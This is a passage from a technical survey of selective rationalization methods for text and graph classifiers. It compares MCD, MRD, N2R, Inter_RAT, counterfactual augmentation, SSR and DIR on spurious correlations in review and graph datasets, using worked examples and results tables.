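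The other experiment starts the selector off with a bad habit. They first trained it to select the first token of positive reviews and not of negative ones, until this code matched the label in roughly 66%, 71% or 75% of cases. Then they trained the whole model as usual, on the palate aspect of the decorrelated beer reviews. FR, the model whose selector and predictor share an encoder, was designed to resist such codes. The table gives F1 against the human annotations:

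| Accuracy of the initial code | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 66% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| About 71% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| About 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 |

RNP never recovered from the stronger codes, but this failure did not show in its accuracy. With the strongest code, its predictor was 87.6% accurate, compared with 84.2% for MCD.

The MCD loss alone can't explain this result, because with exact probabilities it can be zero even when the rationale is only a code for the label information. Suppose the selector picks a lone dash when the smell comment is negative and nothing when it is positive. Whether the dash is selected then conveys all the smell comment's information about the label, so P(Y | Z) equals P(Y | X) and the loss is zero (own reasoning). Liu and colleagues correctly argue that the smell comment blocks the path between such a mask and the label, but this doesn't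 help if the comment isn't in the rationale. Liu and colleagues also point out, in their 2025 work on selector-created correlations, that the pairs of rationales and labels used in training reflect the current selector's choices as well as the data.

Giving RNP's predictor the same full-text training, without changing the selector's objective, would be an easy way to check how much that training contributes. The 2023 experiments don't include this comparison.

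### Looking at what is left over

The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues begins with a criticism of methods, such as INVRAT and causal rationalization, that add a penalty to the MMI criterion:

L(Z) = L_MMI(Z) + λ L_penalty(Z)

They describe the selector's tendency to move from one choice to another as the fall in loss divided by the distance between the two choices in the selector's parameters. Under MMI alone, a selector on noise may move to either taste or smell, and adding a penalty with a small λ doesn't change that. If λ is large, the penalty dominates, and a selector that moves away from taste may end up on noise, which has little or no penalty. Ideally, taste and noise would have exactly the same loss and smell would have a lower one, but this requires a carefully chosen λ.

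Sometimes no λ makes INVRAT's objective lower for noise than for spurious text. In the two-environment example by Chang and colleagues, 50% of labels are positive in one environment and 58% in the other. A remark about the bottle is noise that doesn't predict the label, so knowing the environment helps a little, and the remark has an entropy gap of 0.0047 bits. The overall verdict, which is spurious, has a gap of only 0.0017 bits and a much lower prediction loss, 0.467 bits against 0.995 (own arithmetic), so its objective is lower at every λ. Liu and colleagues assume that noise usually has a smaller penalty than spurious text. That isn't the case here, but their conclusion holds even more strongly. Their criticism only concerns the route the selector takes, and with a suitable λ the smell comment still has the lowest objective of the three single comments.

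Their own criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), ignores what the rationale says and looks only at what is left after removing it:

max KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z)), over masks within the length limit

Deleting the taste comment or a remark about the bottle from a review doesn't change the label's distribution given the remaining text, because the smell comment is still there. Only deleting the smell comment changes it. A selector that picks noise, such as the bottle remark, would therefore gain nothing by switching to the taste comment.

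The beer example from the opening section, in which each link holds with probability 0.9, shows the difference in bits. Higher is better for MMI and MRD, and lower is better for MCD (own arithmetic):

| Rationale | MMI | MCD loss | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smell and noise | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smell and taste | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

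In every row, the MMI and MCD figures add up to 0.531, as the identity requires. Selecting taste instead of noise improves both figures by 0.198 bits, so MCD's selector can end up selecting taste just as RNP's can. Liu and colleagues also note that MCD can't guarantee that spurious text and noise are treated equally. MRD gives both a score of zero, as they claim.

But the last two rows show that this equality ends once the rationale contains the smell comment. With smell removed, the taste comment is the best remaining guide to the label, so removing it too raises the MRD score from 0.333 to 0.531. If the length limit leaves room, a selector trained with MRD will fill it with taste rather than noise. MMI and MCD have the opposite problem, because selecting taste improves their scores before the selector has found smell but makes no difference afterwards.

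MRD's average score equals I(Y; X) − I(Y; X₋Z), so maximizing it means leaving as little information as possible about the label in the unselected text (own derivation). The three-player model, a baseline in INVRAT's experiments, trains its selector to do this too, as well as to predict well from the rationale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods used the unselected text, but say the aim was to make rationales complete, not causal. Their own contribution is to use the unselected text alone.

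MRD trains the predictor on full reviews and on the text left after the rationale is removed, then trains the selector to make the predictor's outputs on these two inputs differ. It never trains the predictor on rationales, so MRD by itself only finds rationales, and a select-then-predict model would need a predictor trained on them afterwards. The 2024 result tables report overlap with human annotations but not accuracy, so they can't show whether MRD's rationales make predictions more robust.

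### When the label affects the text

Reviewers on BeerAdvocate scored the beers themselves, and someone who has just given a low smell score may well write a harsher verdict. The label would then affect the text, contrary to MCD's assumption. The graph by Chang and colleagues includes such an effect. In its first environment, the smell comment, the overall verdict and the palate comment each match the label 90% of the time. Their scores are as follows (own arithmetic):

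| Rationale | MMI | MCD loss | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment (cause) | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.132 |
| Overall verdict (effect) | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.132 |
| Palate comment | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 |

MCD can't separate the three comments because it is identical to MMI. MRD rejects the palate comment because the other two comments already contain all of its information about the label. But MRD can't distinguish the cause from the effect, since in this environment both have exactly the same statistical relation to the label and to the palate comment. The invariance constraint can distinguish them using the second environment.

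When the rationale can hold two comments, MCD selects the smell comment and the verdict, for a loss of zero. This rationale contains the cause along with an effect, which agrees with the half of the theorem that needs no assumption. INVRAT's criterion can accept the same pair. MRD does worse here than with single comments. Whichever pair it removes, the remaining comment matches the label 90% of the time, so all three pairs score 0.211 bits, including the pair without the smell comment (own arithmetic).

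### Two sentences that give the same evidence

Reviewers often repeat themselves. Suppose a review contains two sentences about smell, both of which affect the label, and nothing else of use. They agree in 95% of reviews, and the label then matches them 90% of the time. When they disagree, the label is a coin flip (own arithmetic):

| Rationale | MMI | MCD loss | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0.504 | 0 |
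| One smell sentence | 0.471 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Both smell sentences | 0.504 | 0 | 0.504 |

Under MMI and MCD, almost all the reward comes from the first sentence the selector finds, so it gains little from finding the second. Under MRD, almost all the reward comes from the second. A selector that starts on noise improves its score by only 0.034 bits when it finds one sentence, because the other still reveals the label. The 2024 argument for MRD doesn't cover this case because it treats the causal text as a single block that the selector either picks or misses.

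If the two sentences always agreed, selecting only one would give an MRD score of zero, the same as selecting noise. It would also give an MCD loss of zero, even though the theorem requires a rationale to contain both causes. The two differ because the theorem is about d-separation in the graph, while the loss measures independence in the data. D-separation guarantees independence, but variables can be independent without being d-separated, for example when one cause is an exact copy of another.

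### Results on beer and hotel reviews

Both papers train on the original, correlated beer reviews. The table gives F1 against the annotations, in percent, with about 10% of the words selected. RNP appears twice because the 2023 paper copied its scores from an earlier one, while the 2024 paper has new ones:

| Dataset | RNP, 2023 | RNP, 2024 | FR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 23.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
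| Beer, aroma | 37.6 | 43.5 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 24.0 | 52.4 | 42.3 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | – | 51.4 | – | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | – | 43.1 | – | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | – | 35.6 | – | 35.9 | 36.6 |

MCD beats FR by 11 to 14 points on the beer reviews. For appearance, 94.2% of the words MCD selects lie inside the annotated passages. Those passages make up 18.5% of a review, so a perfect selection of the same size as MCD's would have an F1 of about 68% (own arithmetic). MCD is close to that limit.

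MCD's advantage over RNP depends on which RNP scores we use. With the copied scores, MCD leads by 40 points on appearance and 29 on palate. With the 2024 scores, it leads by only four points on appearance and less than one on palate. Its lead on aroma is 22 points with the 2024 scores, but RNP's standard deviation there was 21.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.8 for MCD. RNP probably found good rationales in some runs and got stuck in others. We would expect this if the two methods share an optimum and MCD reaches it more reliably.

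Better rationales did not consistently lead to more accurate predictions. For aroma, MCD's rationale F1 was 13.7 points higher than FR's, but its accuracy was 87.5% against FR's 87.7%. MCD's accuracy was also slightly lower for palate, at 87.3% against 87.9%, and was clearly higher only for appearance, at 81.5% against 75.8%. Liu and colleagues didn't test either model on reviews with deliberately altered correlations.

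Liu and colleagues tested MRD on the six datasets with about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words selected. MRD had the highest F1 in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was hotel cleanliness at 10%, where NIR, which injects noise into the rationale during training, scored highest, at 37.6. MRD's largest gain over MCD was 10.4 points, for palate at 10%, but the gain was below two points in 11 of the 18 comparisons (own count).

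If MRD selects spurious text when rationales are longer than the annotated passages, its lead over MCD should shrink as rationales lengthen beyond those passages. On the beer reviews, the lead falls from between 1.8 and 10.4 points at 10% rationale length to less than one point at 30% for every aspect. On the hotel reviews, it grows to between 3.3 and 4.7 points. The ratings of different aspects are less correlated in the hotel reviews, so MRD would have less spurious text to select. This could explain why the results differ, but so could other differences between the datasets.

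The opening section's sample review of a yellow wheat beer shows the kind of error MRD is meant to prevent. RNP selected the remarks about taste, and MCD selected the color but also the fruity aroma. MRD selected only remarks about appearance.

### Norms in place of information

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of repeated evidence. Its example is a restaurant review containing the words "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so a selector that has found one half gains little by adding the other.

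To measure this effect, they took the annotated passages of beer and hotel reviews, replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review, and gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. On the aroma reviews, once more than about 60% of the words were original, adding more lowered the cross-entropy only slowly. But the norm of the predictor's internal representation (the length of the vector its encoder produces) grew faster as the passage became more complete.

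They explain this with a finding from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrices respond strongly to only some directions in input space. Text with features the network has learned tends to lie along those directions and produces a long vector, while unfamiliar text tends to be nearly orthogonal to them and produces a short one.

Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), therefore keeps RNP's two networks and changes only the selector's objective:

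- selector: min −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂
- predictor: min H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z)

Here Enc(Z) is the encoder's representation of the rationale. They also tried a version in which the selector minimizes the sum of the norm term and the usual cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gives a stronger signal when the selector has found little of the right text, and the norm gives a stronger one later. The table shows F1 with about 15% of the words selected. A2I is the adversarial method that Liu and colleagues designed against selector-created correlations:

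| Dataset | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

These figures don't show whether N2R is better than MCD or MRD at avoiding spurious features. The main comparisons omit both methods, and the number of beer reviews matches the smaller, decorrelated subset, which has had most of the spurious correlation removed. The norm measures what the predictor has learned to use, so in principle it shouldn't favor causal text over spurious text. A predictor trained on taste comments would presumably produce long vectors for them.

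One example points the other way. Liu and colleagues also trained both models to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. In the photograph they show, RNP selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water, while N2R selected the whole bird.

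## Adjusting for confounders and generating counterfactual texts

Suppose someone could randomly replace the taste comments in thousands of reviews and leave everything else unchanged. This intervention would remove the spurious correlation between taste comments and smell labels, so training on the new reviews would not reward a selector for picking taste comments. Several methods try to imitate such an intervention, either by reweighting the data or by writing altered reviews and adding them to the training set.

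### Backdoor adjustment

Pearl's notation do(Z) means that someone sets Z from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. If we know the confounder U, we can calculate the effect of doing so from ordinary data:

P(Y | do(Z)) = Σᵤ P(Y | Z, u) P(u)

The ordinary probability P(Y | Z) is the same sum with P(u | Z) in place of P(u). Take a positive taste comment in the opening section's example, where U is the beer's hidden quality (own arithmetic):

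1. The smell label is positive for 82% of good beers and 18% of bad ones, whatever the taste comment is.
2. A positive taste comment means a good beer nine times in ten, so P(Y | Z) = 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, as before.
3. Half of all beers are good, so P(Y | do(Z)) = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5.

After adjustment, the taste comment doesn't help predict the label. The probability of a positive label given a positive smell comment is 0.9 both before and after adjustment, because the label matches the smell comment equally often for good and bad beers.

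The formula is valid if U meets the backdoor criterion, which *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) quotes from Pearl and colleagues. U must not be an effect of Z, and it must block every backdoor path from Z to Y. No U works for the overall verdict, because the label affects it directly and that path contains nothing to adjust for. We also have to know U. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023), which applies the adjustment to medical images, states the assumption that we can observe the confounder and divide the data by its values.

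### Inter_RAT and the missing confounder

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the adjustment to rationales with a method called Inter_RAT. In its example, a criminal case, a man punched another during a fight, and the victim fell, hit his head and later died in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter. But intentional homicide is a more common charge and often appears with words about violence and death, so a model can learn to predict it from those words without using the evidence of negligence.

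Their causal graph has a confounder C, the "context prior", that affects the text X, the rationale R and the label Y. They adjust for it twice, replacing P(R | X) with P(R | do(X)) in the selector and P(Y | R) with P(Y | do(R)) in the predictor. They argue that the second adjustment is necessary because a length target longer than the true rationale forces the selector to include some spurious words.

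Since nobody has recorded C, they use the set of labels in its place. Each label i gets a vector cᵢ, and P(cᵢ) is the label's share of the training data. The selector then scores word j as

softmax(W₁ f(xⱼ) + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ))

where f(xⱼ) is the encoded word and λᵢ measures how similar it is to label i's vector. An exact calculation would average the softmax outputs over the labels. Yue and colleagues move the sum inside the softmax because that is cheaper. Inter_RAT adds nothing to the loss, which is still cross-entropy plus RNP's length and continuity penalties. Only the networks change.

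Liu and colleagues object that confounders are extremely hard to measure because datasets usually don't include them. Using the labels instead doesn't solve this. If we treated the label as the confounder c in the predictor's formula, P(Y | R, c) would be 1 for the matching label and 0 otherwise, so the sum would equal the label's overall frequency for every rationale. The adjustment would then remove the smell comment's effect along with the taste comment's (own reasoning). Yue and colleagues describe the labels more cautiously, as partially observed effects of the true confounder, but the formula requires the confounder itself or something else that blocks the path.

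The selector's adjustment has a different problem. A trained selector reads only the text, so nothing else except random sampling can influence its choice, and P(R | do(X)) equals P(R | X). With two labels, the extra term is also small, adding a constant and one sigmoid function of the encoded word to the word's selection score (own derivation). The network could use this to recognize words that resemble a label, but that would not separate "tastes terrific" from "smells great", since both resemble "positive" equally.

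Inter_RAT can be described more modestly as giving the selector and predictor label embeddings, which are vectors that represent the possible answers. Yue and colleagues note its similarity to NeurJudge, an earlier model for legal cases that reads the whole case and uses label embeddings. They show that the two formulas match except for the factor P(cᵢ). On the appearance aspect, where most reviews are positive, Inter_RAT did better when this factor used the true label proportions than when it used equal ones. This shows that the network is sensitive to these proportions, but not that it removes confounding.

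### What Inter_RAT gains

Yue and colleagues trained on the original, correlated BeerAdvocate reviews, with 10%, 20% and 30% of the words selected. The table gives F1 against the human annotations, averaged over the three lengths (own averages). DARE is a method by some of the same researchers that uses the unselected words to guide selection and makes no causal adjustment:

| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
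|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 32.0 | 39.2 | 24.8 |
| INVRAT | 50.8 | 37.1 | 35.1 |
| DARE | 59.0 | 47.0 | 34.3 |
| Inter_RAT | 61.3 | 51.2 | 36.5 |

Inter_RAT beats RNP by 12 to 29 points, but DARE achieves most of that improvement without adjusting for confounders. The RNP scores at 10% are also the low ones from the 2023 comparison with MCD. At that length, Inter_RAT scores 54.6 for appearance and 40.2 for palate, which is lower than what Liu and colleagues got from RNP in 2024.

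The second adjustment has better support. When rationales were short, a version of Inter_RAT that adjusts only the selector predicted palate ratings about as well as the full method. As the length target rose, the full method kept improving, while the selector-only version improved slowly and sometimes got worse. The comparison used about 30,000 development reviews, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the extra label vectors in the full method's predictor.

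On 134,739 Chinese criminal cases, Inter_RAT predicted the charge with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for RNP, 85.4% for INVRAT and 89.9% for NeurJudge. NeurJudge also trains on several related tasks at once, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is what we would expect if label embeddings produced the gain. Three annotators with legal knowledge rated the rationales for 100 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Inter_RAT averaged 4.29, DARE 4.22, ChatGPT 4.14 and RNP 3.49. ChatGPT tended to extract long sentences even when the prompt asked for short ones. None of these experiments changed the correlations from training to testing.

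### Rewriting the rationale for the opposite label

Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, change the training data and leave the MMI criterion as it is. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary select-then-predict model and freeze it.
2. Train two masked language models, which fill in missing words. One learns to write text that the frozen model classifies as positive, the other text that it classifies as negative. A third network tries to tell the results from real reviews, which pushes the writing to be realistic.
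3. In each training review, replace the selected words with text for the opposite label, keep all the other words, and reverse the label.
4. Train a new model on the original and rewritten reviews together, then freeze its selector and fine-tune its predictor on the originals.

Hiding a token, as causal rationalization does, leaves a gap in the text, whereas this method produces a complete review with a new label. Take two reviews and their rewritten versions, assuming that the first selector correctly picked the smell comment:

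| Review | Smell comment | Taste comment | Smell label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original A | great | terrific | positive |
| Original B | stale | awful | negative |
| A rewritten | stale | terrific | negative |
| B rewritten | great | awful | positive |

In the original reviews, the comments on taste and smell both predict the label perfectly. Across all four reviews, "terrific" and "awful" each appear once with each label, so the taste comment carries no information about the label. The smell comment still predicts every label.

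If the first selector picked taste, the rewritten review A describes a beer that smells great but tastes awful, with a negative smell label, and B describes one that smells stale but tastes terrific, with a positive label. After this augmentation, taste, the spurious feature, predicts all four labels, and smell, the correct one, no longer predicts them. The second step doesn't prevent this, because it uses the frozen model to check whether a rewrite has succeeded.

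Plyler and colleagues analyze the cases in between, in which the first selector picks the spurious text in a random fraction α of reviews. Applied to the beer example, where the smell comment matches the label 90% of the time and the taste comment 75.6%, their formulas give the information each comment carries about the label (own arithmetic):

| Training data | Smell comment (bits) | Taste comment (bits) |
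|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.531 | 0.198 |
| Augmented, α = 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Augmented, α = 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.017 |
| Augmented, α = 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Augmented, α = 1 | 0 | 0.198 |

They count the augmentation as beneficial if it increases the causal text's lead in bits, which in this example requires α below about 0.18. This standard may be too strict, since at α = 0.3 the lead is smaller than before but the taste comment is almost useless to a selector. Above about 0.61, the taste comment becomes a better predictor than the causal text.

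The assumption that errors are random seems more doubtful. RNP typically fails by selecting taste in most reviews, which puts α close to 1. The method should therefore help a selector that is right more often than not and harm one that keeps making the same error.

Plyler and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure, starting each round with the improved selector from the previous one. Based on the figures above, repetition would amplify whichever tendency the first selector had. If each new selector finds the better guide, later rounds approach the α = 0 row when α starts below 0.61 and the last row when it starts higher.

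Even a correct rationale may cover only part of the relevant text. In one example, the rewritten smell comment starts with caramel malt and toffee that "dominate the nose", but ends with the original reviewer's complaint that there isn't much to pick out. The label is now positive, so the new selector, trained on the augmented data, learns to ignore a valid remark about smell.

### Results for counterfactual augmentation

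The experiments use hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and beer reviews that Plyler and colleagues attribute to the website RateBeer. There are two beer training sets, one with the usual correlations between aspects and one based on the decorrelated data by Lei and colleagues. All models select 10% of the words. One baseline, factual augmentation, rewrites the rationale for the same label, which tests whether extra text alone helps. Another replaces words in the rationale with their antonyms from a dictionary. The table gives precision against the human annotations, in percent, with standard deviations in brackets:

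| Dataset | No augmentation | Factual | Antonyms | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, location | 26.1 (13.3) | 31.4 (10.4) | 12.3 (3.6) | 39.8 (10.5) |
| Correlated beer, appearance | 56.3 (17.2) | 41.0 (5.1) | 43.3 (16.5) | 67.8 (10.6) |
| Correlated beer, smell | 45.4 (16.5) | 41.7 (23.7) | 11.7 (7.2) | 61.8 (6.8) |
| Correlated beer, palate | 35.0 (8.8) | 32.4 (14.4) | 8.6 (12.3) | 41.2 (1.7) |
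| Decorrelated beer, appearance | 86.9 (7.4) | 82.0 (6.0) | 67.7 (27.7) | 82.8 (8.6) |
| Decorrelated beer, smell | 79.7 (10.6) | 83.6 (3.5) | 9.3 (10.8) | 86.7 (2.9) |
| Decorrelated beer, palate | 46.4 (29.2) | 66.0 (3.8) | 10.8 (11.2) | 67.8 (3.2) |

On the correlated beer reviews, counterfactual augmentation raises precision by 6 to 16 points, while factual augmentation lowers it, so the gain seems to come from reversing the label. On the decorrelated palate reviews, the two work about equally well, so most of the 21-point gain there probably comes from having more text or from avoiding failed runs. Plyler and colleagues report that some runs, mostly of the baselines, ended with a selector that had little or no skill, and these failures produce the largest standard deviations.

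Accuracy did not consistently rise with precision. On the correlated reviews, counterfactual augmentation raised accuracy for smell from 79.5% to 81.8% but lowered it for appearance from 76.4% to 73.3% and for palate from 82.7% to 80.7%. The development reviews contain the same correlations as the training reviews, so a model that doesn't use taste loses a useful clue. A fair test of robustness would need reviews in which those correlations had changed, but Plyler and colleagues didn't run one. They cite earlier work in which models trained on counterfactuals written by crowd workers generalized better to other domains.

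*CREST* (2023) uses counterfactual texts differently in training, by encouraging the rationales for the original and edited texts to agree. To make the edit, a rationalizer marks the words to change and a masked language model rewrites them. If the edit turns "smells great" into "smells stale", the model should select the smell comment in both versions. The resulting rationales reportedly look more plausible to people and make the model's output easier to predict, for both original and edited texts. But agreement alone can't identify the cause, since a model that selects the taste comment in both versions is just as consistent.

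### Using human annotations to find shortcuts

Plyler and colleagues have no way to tell whether the first rationale was right. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses human annotations to check. Its method, shortcuts-fused selective rationalization (SSR), needs marked rationales for 25% of the training examples. SSR first trains an ordinary model without annotations, then runs it on the annotated texts. Any run of three or more words that the model selected but the annotators did not mark counts as a shortcut. In one negative movie review, the model selected a remark that the film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. Yue and colleagues consider this a shortcut because other people's opinions don't determine whether this reviewer liked the film.

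SSR has two ways of using these shortcuts. The uniform version adds a penalty

KL(uniform distribution ‖ predictor's output on the shortcut)

so that the predictor learns to treat the shortcut as uninformative. The virtual version extends this to texts without annotations. A network learns to imitate the internal representation of a shortcut when given the full text, and then generates such representations for the unannotated texts. Training pushes the prediction from each one toward a uniform distribution, through an output layer that the main predictor shares. Both versions can also use extra training texts in which random or similar words replace the shortcut and the label stays the same. Plyler and colleagues rewrite what the selector chose, whereas SSR replaces what it shouldn't have chosen.

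The definition of a shortcut probably counts some valid evidence as shortcuts. In the movie dataset, annotated passages average 54 words in test reviews of 835 words, or about 6.5%, but the model selects about 10%. Even if it found every annotated word, around a third of its selection would lie outside the annotations (own arithmetic). Some of those words may be valid reasons that the annotators didn't mark, and the penalty trains the predictor to ignore them too.

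Yue and colleagues tested SSR on five datasets from ERASER, a benchmark with human rationales, using BERT for all networks. The table gives F1 against the annotations, in percent, before data augmentation. AT-BMC is a leading method that trains on all the annotated rationales:

| Dataset | No annotations | Inter_RAT | 25% annotated | SSR, uniform | SSR, virtual | AT-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
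| Movie reviews | 28.1 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| MultiRC (questions) | 23.9 | 30.7 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 61.1 |
| BoolQ (questions) | 19.7 | 21.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 43.8 | 52.1 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 8.9 | 9.9 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 31.3 | 18.6 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 25.4 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 71.1 |

On MultiRC, the annotations alone add more than 31 points, and the shortcuts add at most 1.6 more. SSR outperforms the plain model given the same annotations in every row, but other methods with 25% of the annotations do better on BoolQ (51.0) and FEVER (63.9). Inter_RAT's large lead over the basic model on beer reviews almost disappears on three of these datasets. On the movie reviews, INVRAT, Inter_RAT and MCD all score between 28.6 and 29.1.

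Replacing the shortcuts with similar words had mixed effects. For the uniform version, it raised F1 on the movie reviews from 33.2 to 35.6 but lowered F1 on MultiRC from 56.2 to 42.7. When all the rationales were annotated, adding the uniform penalty to AT-BMC also raised F1 on the movie reviews, from 40.2 to 43.2.

They also ran an out-of-distribution test. Models trained on the movie reviews, which ordinary viewers wrote, had to classify reviews from IMDB, which are similar, and from SST-2, which are short comments by professional critics. The figures are weighted F1 for the sentiment label:

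| Model | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 85.3 | 45.3 |
| 25% annotated | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SSR, uniform | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| SSR, virtual | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| SSR, virtual, with similar-word replacement | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The model without annotations does no better than guessing on SST-2. Penalizing shortcuts improves on the annotated baseline by about four points, and replacing them adds another 3.6 points. This is direct evidence that removing suspected shortcuts can help on a different kind of text, although SST-2 reviews differ in length and style and don't reverse any known correlation.

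The much larger jump, from 45.3 to 75.9, has two possible causes. On annotated examples, the second model's selector learns from human rationales and its predictor trains on the full reviews, while the first model does neither. Yue and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, and they didn't test a full-text classifier on SST-2.

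## Invariant subgraphs as rationales for graph classifiers

SSR replaces suspected shortcuts in a text with other words. Several methods for graphs do something similar throughout training, keeping the part of the graph that the selector chose and swapping the rest for parts of other graphs. If the selector has found the cause of the label, a swap leaves the label unchanged, and the model can learn to ignore everything else. Otherwise, the swaps can make the model rely more on shortcuts.

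A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and a graph classifier gives the whole molecule one label, such as whether it dissolves in water. Most graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN gives each node v a vector hᵥ that describes the node, then updates it several times using the vectors of its neighbors:

new hᵥ = q(hᵥ, {hᵤ : u is a neighbor of v})

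Here q is a small neural network. After the last update, the GNN adds up or averages the node vectors and predicts the label from the result.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022) use solubility as an example in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. A molecule with a hydroxy group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom, –OH) often dissolves in water. The group is attached to a scaffold, the framework of rings and chains that makes up most of the molecule. If most of the hydroxy groups in the training data are on the same scaffold, a GNN could predict solubility from the scaffold alone. It would then be wrong about molecules that have this scaffold but no hydroxy group. A good rationale would contain the hydroxy group and leave out the scaffold.

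### Discovering invariant rationales

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known swapping method, DIR. They assume that every graph divides into a causal part C, which alone determines the label, and a remainder S. DIR doesn't need environment labels, because it treats each possible remainder as an environment of its own. For each batch of training graphs:

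1. The selector, a GNN, computes a vector zᵢ for every node and scores the edge between nodes i and j as σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function.
2. The highest-scoring edges, a fixed fraction r of the total, become the rationale. The other edges form the complement.
3. A second GNN encodes the rationale and the complement separately. One classifier turns the encoded rationale into label scores ŷ_c, and a shortcut classifier turns the encoded complement into label scores ŷ_s.
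4. DIR pairs each complement s with every rationale in the batch and combines their scores as ŷ = ŷ_c ⊙ σ(ŷ_s).
5. The average loss of the combined predictions for one complement is its risk, R(s).

The selector, the second GNN and the rationale's classifier then learn to reduce

mean of R(s) + λ × variance of R(s), over the complements s

The shortcut classifier learns to predict the label from the complement, and its loss doesn't affect the other networks. After training, the model uses only ŷ_c, so it is an ordinary select-then-predict model.

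Despite the name "intervention", DIR never builds a new graph. A swapped-in complement affects the prediction only through the weights σ(ŷ_s).

### One batch of three graphs

In a common type of test graph, a small shape called a motif determines the label and is attached to a larger shape called a base. In a hypothetical training set, houses mostly appear on trees and cycles on ladders. A batch contains a house on a tree, a cycle on a ladder and a house on a ladder. All scores in this example are invented.

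If the selector picks the motifs, the complements are a tree and two ladders. Let ŷ_c give the correct label a score of 3 and the other label a score of 1. The shortcut classifier associates trees with houses, so a tree gives "house" a weight of 0.8 and "cycle" a weight of 0.2. A ladder does the opposite. With the tree swapped in, the scores for a house become 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The softmax gives "house" a probability of 0.90, and the loss is −log 0.90, or 0.105. The other losses follow in the same way:

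| Complement | House on tree | Cycle on ladder | House on ladder | R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.105 | 0.798 | 0.105 | 0.336 |
| Ladder | 0.798 | 0.105 | 0.798 | 0.567 |
| Ladder | 0.798 | 0.105 | 0.798 | 0.567 |

The mean risk is 0.490 and the variance is 0.012.

If the selector picks the bases instead, the complements are two houses and a cycle. The rationale's classifier predicts a house for the tree and a cycle for both ladders, again with scores of 3 and 1. Motifs determine the label, so the shortcut classifier is more confident, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The risk is 0.534 when a house is swapped in and 1.363 when the cycle is. The mean is 0.810 and the variance is 0.153, so both terms of the loss are higher than when the selector picks the motifs.

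The variance term is less useful than it looks, though. Adding a cycle on a tree would give the batch two graphs with each label. Every complement would help one label exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the variance would be zero for either rationale. The mean would still favor the motifs, at 0.452 against 1.115 (own arithmetic). In datasets with balanced labels, most of DIR's benefit may therefore come from the mean.

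Wu and colleagues prove that the true function from C to the label minimizes the mean risk, and that its risk has zero variance, as long as S does not cause C. If only one subset of the graph can serve as C, no other function does as well. The theorem concerns interventions on the true remainder, but the algorithm swaps whatever the selector left out. Wu and colleagues also give an example of a graph that cannot be divided into C and S. If house motifs form a ring and the ring shape is the spurious feature, removing the ring also breaks up the houses.

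### Spurious-Motif

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, a set of 18,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, house or crane) to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training graphs, each motif appears with its matching base with probability b and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. The test graphs combine motifs and bases at random and are larger, with 89 nodes on average instead of 25.

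The table gives test accuracy in percent. With three labels, guessing would score about 33%. Pooling is a method that selects nodes without any protection against spurious features:

| Model | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN (ERM) | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| SAG pooling | 45.2 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.6 |
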